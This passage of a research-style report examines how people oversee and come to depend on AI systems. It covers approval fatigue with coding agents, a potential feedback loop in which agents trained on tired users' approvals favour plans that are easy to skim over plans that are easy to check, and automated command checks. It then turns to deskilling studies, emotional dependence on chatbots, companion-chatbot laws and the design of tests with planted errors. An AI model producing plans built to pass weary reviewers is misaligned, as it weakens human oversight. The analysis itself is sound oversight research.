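Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, had too much work, or slipped into approving by habit. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because reviewers mostly comment on problems. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read just as carefully. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period.

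Chat users seem to delegate less as they gain experience, unlike Claude Code users. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index, experienced chatbot users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new users to simply hand over an instruction, and more likely to work through a task in several rounds. A standard therefore can't assume that people delegate more with practice.

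### Why many requests weaken attention to each

Fatigue is the simplest reason users approve requests without checking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests make users less careful until approval becomes a reflex, and warns that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Habit adds to the problem, because nearly every request is harmless and reading them all closely almost never makes a difference.

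The cost rule suggests another reason, which would apply even to someone who never got tired. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and reading one properly takes 15 seconds. Once every ten working days, or once in 2,000 requests, it proposes something that would take five hours (18,000 seconds) to repair. The expected loss from approving a request unread is therefore nine seconds. Reading takes longer than that, so the user would save time overall by approving every request unread. Now suppose the agent asks about only the ten riskiest steps each day, and these include the dangerous one when it occurs. The expected loss per unread request rises to 180 seconds, so the user has good reason to spend 15 seconds reading each one. This works only if something reliable picks the ten steps.

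Users who get too many approval requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of its 290 reports, and some of those users had faced hundreds of requests per session. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Approvals given out of fatigue can lead to wrong predictions by the product as well as wrong conclusions by its maker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against tools that use past approvals to predict what a user will allow, because repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline instead of growing trust. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One person interviewed for the paper refused several requests, saw the agent try another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. When an agent asks for approval only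 after doing something irreversible, the interaction is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents makes them hard to oversee, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires attention, an understanding of what it is currently doing, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. But agents produce plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and users must pursue a goal and guard against harm at the same time, so they take shortcuts. As the agent does more, users practise the work less and find it harder to judge.

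They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers judge agents by approvals and completed tasks, and can also train agents on them. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check, which would make the next round of oversight worse.

The evidence about attention is fairly convincing. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting damage is thinner, at least for agents. It includes developers' complaints about their own attention and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is far from showing that they would be worse at supervising one. Measured loss of skill is a separate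 question, and most of the research on it concerns other kinds of automation and AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop only as "potential".

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. The second is that better tools would help. They agree, but say that no interface can fix long shifts or an overseer's lack of expertise. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reject this, partly because models trained on people's preferences inherit people's weaknesses.

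The best reply is that people shouldn't be asked to approve every step. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped only six that it had let through. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each blocked, and Anthropic had a product to promote, but the gap is very large. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In February it had argued that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

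Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of this, since their own remedies include automated checks and limits on which steps need approval. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone who mostly watches can still intervene when needed.

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and deal with the failures. But people are bad at monitoring, and the failures are the hardest part of the job. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* applies her argument to AI. It cites a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. It also describes a 1985 China Airlines flight whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented.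 The plane fell 30,000 feet before they regained control. Airlines now make pilots practise handling planted faults in simulators, but hardly anyone who uses an office agent has to do similar training.

Anthropic's data on interruptions suggest that experienced users aren't passive, but only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it, whereas Daniel can't test a discharge before he sends the patient home.

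Claude Code's auto mode has a small version of Bainbridge's problem. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may not have read a command for hours, then has to judge the kind of action that the automated check kept blocking. A tester could measure how well users make these decisions, which would be better evidence of their oversight than the number of requests they approved.

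## Dependence that builds up over time

A tester can watch Daniel for one shift and count the wrong rankings he accepts, but can't tell from that count whether he caught more of them before the program arrived. To measure the effect of long use, someone has to test him at least twice, for example in his first and twentieth weeks with the program, and compare the results.

The tester also has to test people without the program. Suppose that in his first week Daniel sorts 80% of patients correctly on his own and 88% with the program. By week 20 he still sorts 88% correctly with it, but only 70% without it. Any test with the program running would give the same result in both weeks, so the hospital would discover the loss during an outage.

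People use "dependence" for at least three different things:

- **Loss of skill:** someone does a task worse without the system than they used to.
- **Emotional dependence:** someone feels that they need the system and is distressed without it.
- **Handing over judgement:** someone lets the system settle what they believe, what matters to them or how they should act.

Each kind of dependence can occur without the others. Daniel could lose his skill at spotting blood clots even if he dislikes the program. Ruth might talk to a chatbot every evening and miss it badly when it is offline, but still make her own decisions. Someone else might feel nothing for the chatbot, but ask it whether to forgive her brother and do whatever it advises. A questionnaire about attachment would detect only Ruth's dependence.

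### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

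The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI may have left them less motivated and less focused without it.

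The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained, but they couldn't adjust for differences missing from the records. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) says this time could have strongly affected the result.

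Another figure in the study is also a reason for caution about blaming lost skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, still below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the AI's help, whereas a change in the patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

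*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the number did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, barely changed.

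A Norwegian trial measured how well doctors detect polyps after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
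|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any lapse in their attention may have passed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss, since the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

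*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study. That is too little evidence to assume that every medical AI erodes skill, but enough to justify checking. As the Polish arrangement suggests, a hospital can check by switching its AI off on some days and comparing its doctors' unaided results over time.

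### What students learn with an AI tutor

Students face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors gave their classes access to an AI tutor for one semester. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in online course activities by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

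This is weaker evidence that AI tutoring harms learning than it first appears, because few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever did, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole fall in grades came from these users, they would have lost roughly 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. A loss that large isn't credible, so some of the fall must have had another cause, perhaps something the instructors did differently, or chance.

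The tool also did little tutoring. It had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the semester. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and about 11% were for practice or test preparation. The trial is therefore better evidence about making a chatbot available than about becoming dependent on one. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), Maryland's provost said the university had no clear findings. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that she had asked for the study before deploying the tool to all 40,000 students, and the university was still holding off on that in October.

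A larger trial found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes, covering 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more, with no change in engagement. "Access to AI" can evidently mean very different things, so a rule for schools would have to specify what the tool does when a student asks for the answer.

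Shorter experiments isolate the effect of taking AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a study of 1,222 people, participants who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often once it was removed than people who had never had it. These effects appeared within one session, so the experiments don't show whether they would grow over 20 weeks or fade as people got used to switching between working with and without AI.

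In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which could explain the difference. But the users' scores with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it, so an employer that judges a trainee by assisted work might overrate what the trainee can do alone.

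Asking people about their own skill is a poor substitute for testing it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%. The paper calls this skill erosion, but the participants could equally have been overconfident at the start and become more realistic.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

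*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on emotional dependence, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. A questionnaire scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The trial compared average scores and didn't count how many people were dependent.

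After allowing for the time people spent, the trial found that people with the expressive voice ended up 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than people who typed. People given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than people who chose their own. These differences are very small, but they are the opposite of what one might expect from a warm voice and intimate topics. They suggest that a rule aimed only at products that look like companions could miss some dependence on general assistants.

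People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial more dependent and lonelier, and they socialised less with other people. This result looks most like dependence building up, but the researchers assigned only the voice and the topic, not the time, so people who were becoming attached may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use made people more dependent. The first dependence scores, which averaged 1.45, came after a week of use, so any change during that week is missing.

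OpenAI later measured emotional reliance in real use of ChatGPT, meaning attachment at the expense of users' relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

This figure can't be compared with the trial's scores, because it counts people above a threshold instead of averaging across everyone. It also doesn't show how dependence develops, since the same people might appear every week and be getting worse, or different people might each be having one bad week. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests score the model's replies, so they could show that a model encourages a lonely user to call a friend,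 but not whether the user does.

### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to have one of these effects, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values.

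One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, a mild case is a user who occasionally asks the chatbot's opinion. A moderate case is a user who regularly relies on it to decide what is right, for instance by asking whether they are a good person. A severe case is a user who systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret about following advice or real-world action based on a false belief.

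| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values | 0.018% |
| Signs of value judgements that weren't the user's own | None detected |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's messages word for word. Some users who had sent such messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

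Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount signs of actual harm, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Their count of severe cases could be too high or too low. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a case "severe" when a person would have said "moderate" still meets that standard.

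The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether someone who first asked about one text message later came to ask about every one. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed too. Even a real increase across all users wouldn't show that any one user was handing over more than before.

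Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more positively than average. A provider that trains its model on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, and a standard that measured satisfaction would reward the provider for doing so.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have moved faster than standards committees on this subject. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law on AI companions had already taken effect in November 2025. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. The table gives the draft's terms, which may have changed since.

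| | California | New York | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets reminders | Users the operator knows are minors | All users | All users |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | At the start, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours | After two hours of continuous use, at first use or a new login, and on signs of dependence |
| What the reminder says | Take a break; the chatbot isn't human | The chatbot isn't human | Pause after two hours; on the other occasions, the content comes from AI |
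| Duty to look for dependence | No | No | Yes, and to intervene |

Both US laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. In California, the operator must publish this protocol. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator must also tell users of any age that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors and must report each year how many users they referred to crisis services.

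An earlier version of California's bill would have given everyone the three-hourly break reminder, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version that would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Those clauses dealt with the causes of dependence more directly than any reminder, but the final law omits them. It also limits the break reminder to known minors, so Ruth, who is 58, wouldn't get one.

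California's break reminder, triggered after three hours, is poorly suited to dependence that builds up over weeks. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would spend 280 hours with it over 20 weeks without ever triggering the reminder. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, yet longer daily use was still associated with greater dependence. China's draft addresses this more directly, because signs of dependence can trigger a response however short the session. But the provider would have to monitor private conversations closely to judge a user's emotional state, and it would need a definition of dependence that a regulator could check.

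We don't know whether the reminders work. Fang and colleagues didn't test any, and neither US law requires operators to test them. California's annual report will show how many users received a crisis referral, but not how many took a break. The message itself may not help either, because someone can know that a companion isn't human and still feel unable to do without it, just as Ruth knew she was asking a chatbot about her leg. An operator could find out fairly cheaply by giving some users reminders and others none, then comparing their use and dependence scores months later.

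### When dependence is a harm

People depend on spectacles and calculators all their lives, and nobody proposes periodic reminders to stop using them. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power over his life. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on it.

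Relying on spectacles is harmless partly because the wearer notices at once when they break. Calculators make most people slower at mental arithmetic, but they almost never give wrong answers, and someone who can still estimate will notice if a mistyped number makes a restaurant bill come to £4,000. Daniel's program gives no sign when it misses a clot. He needs his own skill to catch its mistakes, so losing that skill would remove the safeguard the hospital is counting on. The same worry is behind the argument that overseeing agents wears down the overseer.

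The answer can change as the system improves. If the program became so accurate that Daniel's corrections did more harm than good, his lost skill would matter only during outages, and the hospital could prepare for those with regular practice or a backup. For a student, though, learning the skill may be the purpose of the course, and a student who writes an excellent essay with an AI's help may still be unable to write the next one without it.

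Emotional dependence is harder to judge, because distress at separation is a normal part of loving someone. A high score on Fang and colleagues' scale doesn't show that a person is worse off. For a housebound widower, an evening conversation with a chatbot may be the best companionship available, and taking it away could hurt him. There is more reason for concern if he stops answering his daughter's calls, or if he wants to cut down and can't. Another concern is that the company that controls the chatbot may profit from longer conversations and can change the chatbot's personality overnight.

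Deferring to someone else's judgement isn't always a harm either. Patients defer to doctors, who know more than they do about blood clots, and Ruth would be wise to follow a chatbot that told her to have her leg examined today. But no chatbot knows more than she does about whether she wants to stay married, although it may help her think about it. If she asks it that question every week and does what it says, high satisfaction ratings don't show that this is harmless, since users rated such conversations above average. Asking her some months later whether she still regards the decision as her own would be more informative.

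## How a test with people would be run

A tester who wants to know how people interpret, trust or rely on a system has to decide whom to study, what to show them and how to find out what they did. The four main options are to run a laboratory experiment, follow people in ordinary life, read the logs of past conversations, or use a second AI model to simulate the user.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

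Bean and colleagues' trial shows how much a test can miss if it leaves people out. The models named relevant conditions far more often on their own than people did with their help. The scenarios were the same, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the gap. The trial needed a control group to show that people were worse at naming conditions with a chatbot than without one.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports three problems. People often didn't know what information the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Replies often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart. A tester could catch the second problem with a benchmark by rewording each question several times, but the other two depend on what people leave out of their questions and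 which advice they take from a reply.

*AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026) adds that people tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were, with or without a chatbot, and that the chatbots didn't reliably correct this. Testing the model alone could not have revealed that tendency, which a chatbot has to overcome for someone like Ruth to see a doctor today.

Testing the person and the model separately isn't enough, because the two together may not perform somewhere in between. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the combination did worse at naming conditions than either alone. Singh (2025) found something similar in a simulation of people and AI choosing routes through terrain with roadside bombs, where the combined systems didn't fall between the expected extremes. The simulation is weaker evidence than the trial because it had to assume how people behave.

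The trial used models that are now old, so its results can't show how people would do with newer ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the newer ChatGPT Health, but they used written cases and no patients, so their results can't show this either. A newer model might help people more, for instance by asking Ruth about recent travel. But it could also score 99% on written cases without asking about travel, because a written case already includes the flight. To find out, someone has to repeat the trial with the newer model and new participants.

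### Four designs for one sore leg

In a laboratory experiment, which can also take place online, the tester controls what people see. Suppose 800 adults in their fifties and sixties read a description of Ruth's situation and ask a chatbot what to do. The tester randomly gives half the correct reply and half the wrong one, then asks everyone what they would do next. With 400 people in each group, the tester could measure the difference between the groups to within about seven percentage points and be fairly sure that the difference in replies caused it.

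However, the participants aren't in pain and don't stand to lose a shift's pay by seeing a doctor. They also know about the flight because the description mentions it, whereas the real Ruth may not realise that it matters. The tester can reduce this problem by mentioning the flight among other details of her week, but can't fully recreate her situation. A small preliminary study in which a dozen people think aloud while they read the reply may also show why they miss "today", which the answers of 800 people wouldn't reveal.

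In a field test, people use the system for their own purposes. The tester might recruit people with a new symptom, randomly give half of them access to the chatbot, and phone everyone two days later to ask what they did. Only this design would show that Ruth understood the reply but couldn't afford to miss work, or that the receptionist offered her an appointment the following week.

A tester can't deliberately give the wrong reply to someone who may have a blood clot. A responsible tester would also have a clinician read the conversations and step in when a reply was dangerous, which would change the outcome the test was meant to measure. Dangerous replies would also be rare. If the chatbot erred in 2% of 1,000 conversations, the tester would have only 20 wrong replies to study. With that few, the tester could estimate how often people followed them only to within about 22 percentage points.

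Field tests are also slow to arrange. Rao, Keller and colleagues' NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with people. A provider could release another version of the chatbot in that time.

Usage logs record what large numbers of people actually typed. From 10,000 conversations about leg pain, a provider could count how many people mentioned recent travel without being asked, how many mentioned it when the chatbot asked, and how many were never asked. The provider would learn a lot about the output and the conversation that led to it. But Ruth's log ends when she closes the window and doesn't include her diagnosis, so the provider can't tell whether the reply was right or whether she followed it.

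Hospital logs are better on both points because they can link each of Daniel's decisions to what doctors later found. But they don't record what he thought before he saw the ranking. They also leave out people who use other tools, such as staff who put work questions to a chatbot on their own phones. Participants in NIST's workshops described this kind of use as a real problem for monitoring.

In a test with simulated users, the tester gives a second model the facts about Ruth and instructs it to talk like a worried 58-year-old. The tester can run thousands of these conversations overnight, changing what "Ruth" mentions each time, to find out whether the chatbot ever fails to ask about travel. This is a good way to find faults in the chatbot, but it can show what people would do with the reply only if the second model behaves as they would.

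| | Laboratory experiment | Field test | Usage logs | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | Participants playing Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | A model playing Ruth |
| Can the tester supply wrong health advice? | Yes, if people know the case is invented | Not safely | No | Yes |
| What the tester learns about the next step | What people say they would do | What people report doing | Little after a chat; more from hospital records | What the second model produces |
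| Can it show that the reply changed a person's decision? | Yes, with random assignment | It can show the effect of access, if access is random | Rarely | No |
| How easily the tester can repeat it after an update | Needs new participants | Needs new participants and follow-up | Cheaply, once people have used the new version | Overnight |

The designs work best together. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) suggests using what researchers observe in people to build better tests of the model. For example, a provider could use the opening messages that people really send about leg pain in its overnight tests, instead of tidy summaries. It could then run a laboratory experiment on the replies that look most likely to mislead.

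### Whether a model can stand in for Ruth

The best evidence so far suggests that simulated users don't behave like real ones. Payne and colleagues conclude from the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' trial that such simulations don't reliably predict performance with people. If they did, most of the other designs would be unnecessary.

A likely reason is that a model playing a patient is given the whole case and describes it clearly. It also reads every line of a long reply. A tester could instruct it to forget details, skim and lose interest, but would have to study real people to find out how often they do these things.

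Schwartz and Waters (2026) also object, in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, that scripted agents follow fixed patterns and so can miss effects that build up over time, such as a person's growing reliance on a system. For example, a simulated Daniel who starts afresh with every patient will never get used to the program being right.

One trial with ten scenarios and three older models doesn't show that every simulated user will fail. A provider that wants to use simulated users should first run the same scenarios with people and compare the results, including how much each group's results change when the product changes. Suppose rewording a reply raises the share of real people who act on it correctly from 40% to 41%, but raises the share of simulated users who do so from 80% to 95%. The simulation would correctly show that the new wording is better, but the provider would think it had nearly solved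 a problem that it had barely reduced. The provider would also need to repeat the comparison whenever the model being tested or the model simulating users changed.

### How many wrong answers a test needs

To find out how often people accept wrong outputs, a tester needs wrong outputs, and a good system produces few of them. The usual formula for the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

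Here *p* is the rate the tester expects, *m* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the hospital expects nurses to accept about half of the program's wrong rankings and wants to know the rate to within five percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 wrong rankings.

If the program is wrong about 2% of patients, the hospital needs about 19,250 patients (385 / 0.02) to collect 385 wrong rankings. A department that sees 150 people a day would take a little over four months to see that many. Someone would also have to check every case to find the wrong rankings, which would take about 1,600 hours at five minutes per case. Rao and colleagues cite research describing correct answers for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", which suggests that five minutes is optimistic.

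A more accurate program takes longer to test because it makes fewer errors to study. With an error rate of 0.2%, the hospital would need more than 190,000 patients, which would take three and a half years, and the provider would probably have replaced the program by then. Accepting a margin of error of ten percentage points instead of five would reduce the number of wrong rankings needed to 97, or 4,850 patients at the 2% error rate. But a result of "somewhere between 40% and 60%" may be too vague to compare two products.

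Some measures need even more cases. The holding ratio, for example, counts only cases where the person was right at first. If Daniel's first answer is right in half the cases the program gets wrong, the hospital needs twice as many cases.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If Daniel judged all 385 wrong rankings, the hospital would learn a good deal about Daniel and very little about nurses. Even with several nurses, each one's answers tend to resemble each other, because some nurses are more trusting than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of cases by

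1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

where *k* is the number of wrong rankings that each nurse sees and *r* is how alike one nurse's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different nurses) to 1 (always the same). If each nurse sees 20 wrong rankings and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The hospital then needs about 1,120 wrong rankings, judged by 56 nurses. The true value of *r* is something a small pilot would have to estimate.

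### Planting errors, and what they do to people

Testers get around the shortage by planting errors. They use notes from past or invented patients, replace some of the program's right rankings with wrong ones, and count how many the nurses correct. Because testers know which rankings are wrong, nobody has to audit thousands of cases. No patient's care depends on the nurses' answers.

Planted errors can change the behaviour under test. If a fifth of the rankings are wrong, nurses will soon notice and start checking everything. They would then catch more errors than on an ordinary night, when only one ranking in 50 is wrong. They might also overturn more of the right rankings, so the test could understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance. Badly chosen errors also distort the result. Almost any nurse would correct a "non-urgent" label on a patient who has stopped breathing, but that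 is little evidence that they would catch a less obvious error, such as the same label on a patient with a swollen calf.

The most direct remedy is to test more people while keeping errors as rare as they are in practice. Each nurse could judge 50 patients, only one of them with a wrong ranking. The multiplier is then 1, because each nurse contributes one wrong ranking, but the hospital needs 385 nurses.

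| Share of rankings that are wrong | Nurses | Patients each nurse judges | Total time at two minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 100 | 187 hours |
| 2% | 385 | 50 | 642 hours |

Few hospitals could provide 385 emergency nurses for a test, so a provider would have to recruit them from many hospitals. Anthropic's experiment with programming agents used one dangerous command per tester, and its 1,053 testers were enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about two percentage points. Giving each tester only one error also suits Ruth's chatbot, because people often ask about a symptom only once, and a single wrong reply gives them no reason to become suspicious.

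A cheaper remedy is to run a large test with frequent errors and a smaller one with rare errors, and see whether people catch a smaller share of the rare ones. The smaller test will be imprecise, so it can reveal a large effect but not rule out a modest one. The tester can also compare the test with ordinary work. If Daniel overturns 1% of the program's rankings on a normal night but 8% of the correct ones in the test, the test has probably made him more suspicious. The hospital already has the logs for this check, though it should compare similar patients.

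The tester can make planted errors realistic by using mistakes the program has made. Somebody has to find those mistakes first, and the next version may make different kinds of mistakes. The hospital also needs permission to use the records, or has to disguise them well enough that nobody can identify the patients.

Planting errors during a real shift would give more realistic results, but no hospital should put a wrong ranking on a real patient. It could add fictitious patients to the queue instead, though staff would spend time on them that real patients need. Staff should know beforehand that some cases will be fictitious, even if they don't know which, and that warning may make them more careful. If the screen shows Daniel immediately afterwards that he missed a planted error, the test also trains him. That may be good for his patients, but his later answers no longer show how a nurse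 without that feedback behaves. A tester who wants only a measurement should save the feedback until the end.

### What current frameworks measure in people

The term "human interaction evaluation" comes from a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* developed the idea into a method the following year. It defines such an evaluation as an assessment of the process or outcome of a person interacting with a model, and distinguishes controlled studies from those in real settings. It doesn't prescribe a set of measures. A tester first chooses the harm to study, such as over-reliance, then describes the context of use, then decides what to record, which might include clicks, edits and the final decision.

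The paper also reviewed 21 existing evaluations. Few targeted a particular population or justified their choice of participants, and many of those that compared groups of users did so only after collecting the data. This matters for Ruth because a study of whoever signs up online may include few people her age.

NIST tried a version of the approach in its pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. Each was a safe substitute for something riskier. The TV task, for example, represented protecting private information. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to break them, and with people who used them more or less normally.

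ARIA calls this last part "field testing", but participants worked on set tasks in a test environment, so it was closer to a laboratory experiment than to observing everyday use. According to the full report, NIST (2025) asked them afterwards to rate the information and to say how far they agreed with "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". It also asked how likely they were to prepare the meal, take the trip or watch the series. These questions measure trust and intentions, but nobody checked whether participants went on to cook the meal.

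Annotators separately scored 508 conversations from all parts of the pilot. NIST published example results for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. Five of the annotators' questions appear in the results for both the fixed prompts and the field test, so averaging those five compares the two more fairly than the overall scores do.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field test |
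|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.84 |

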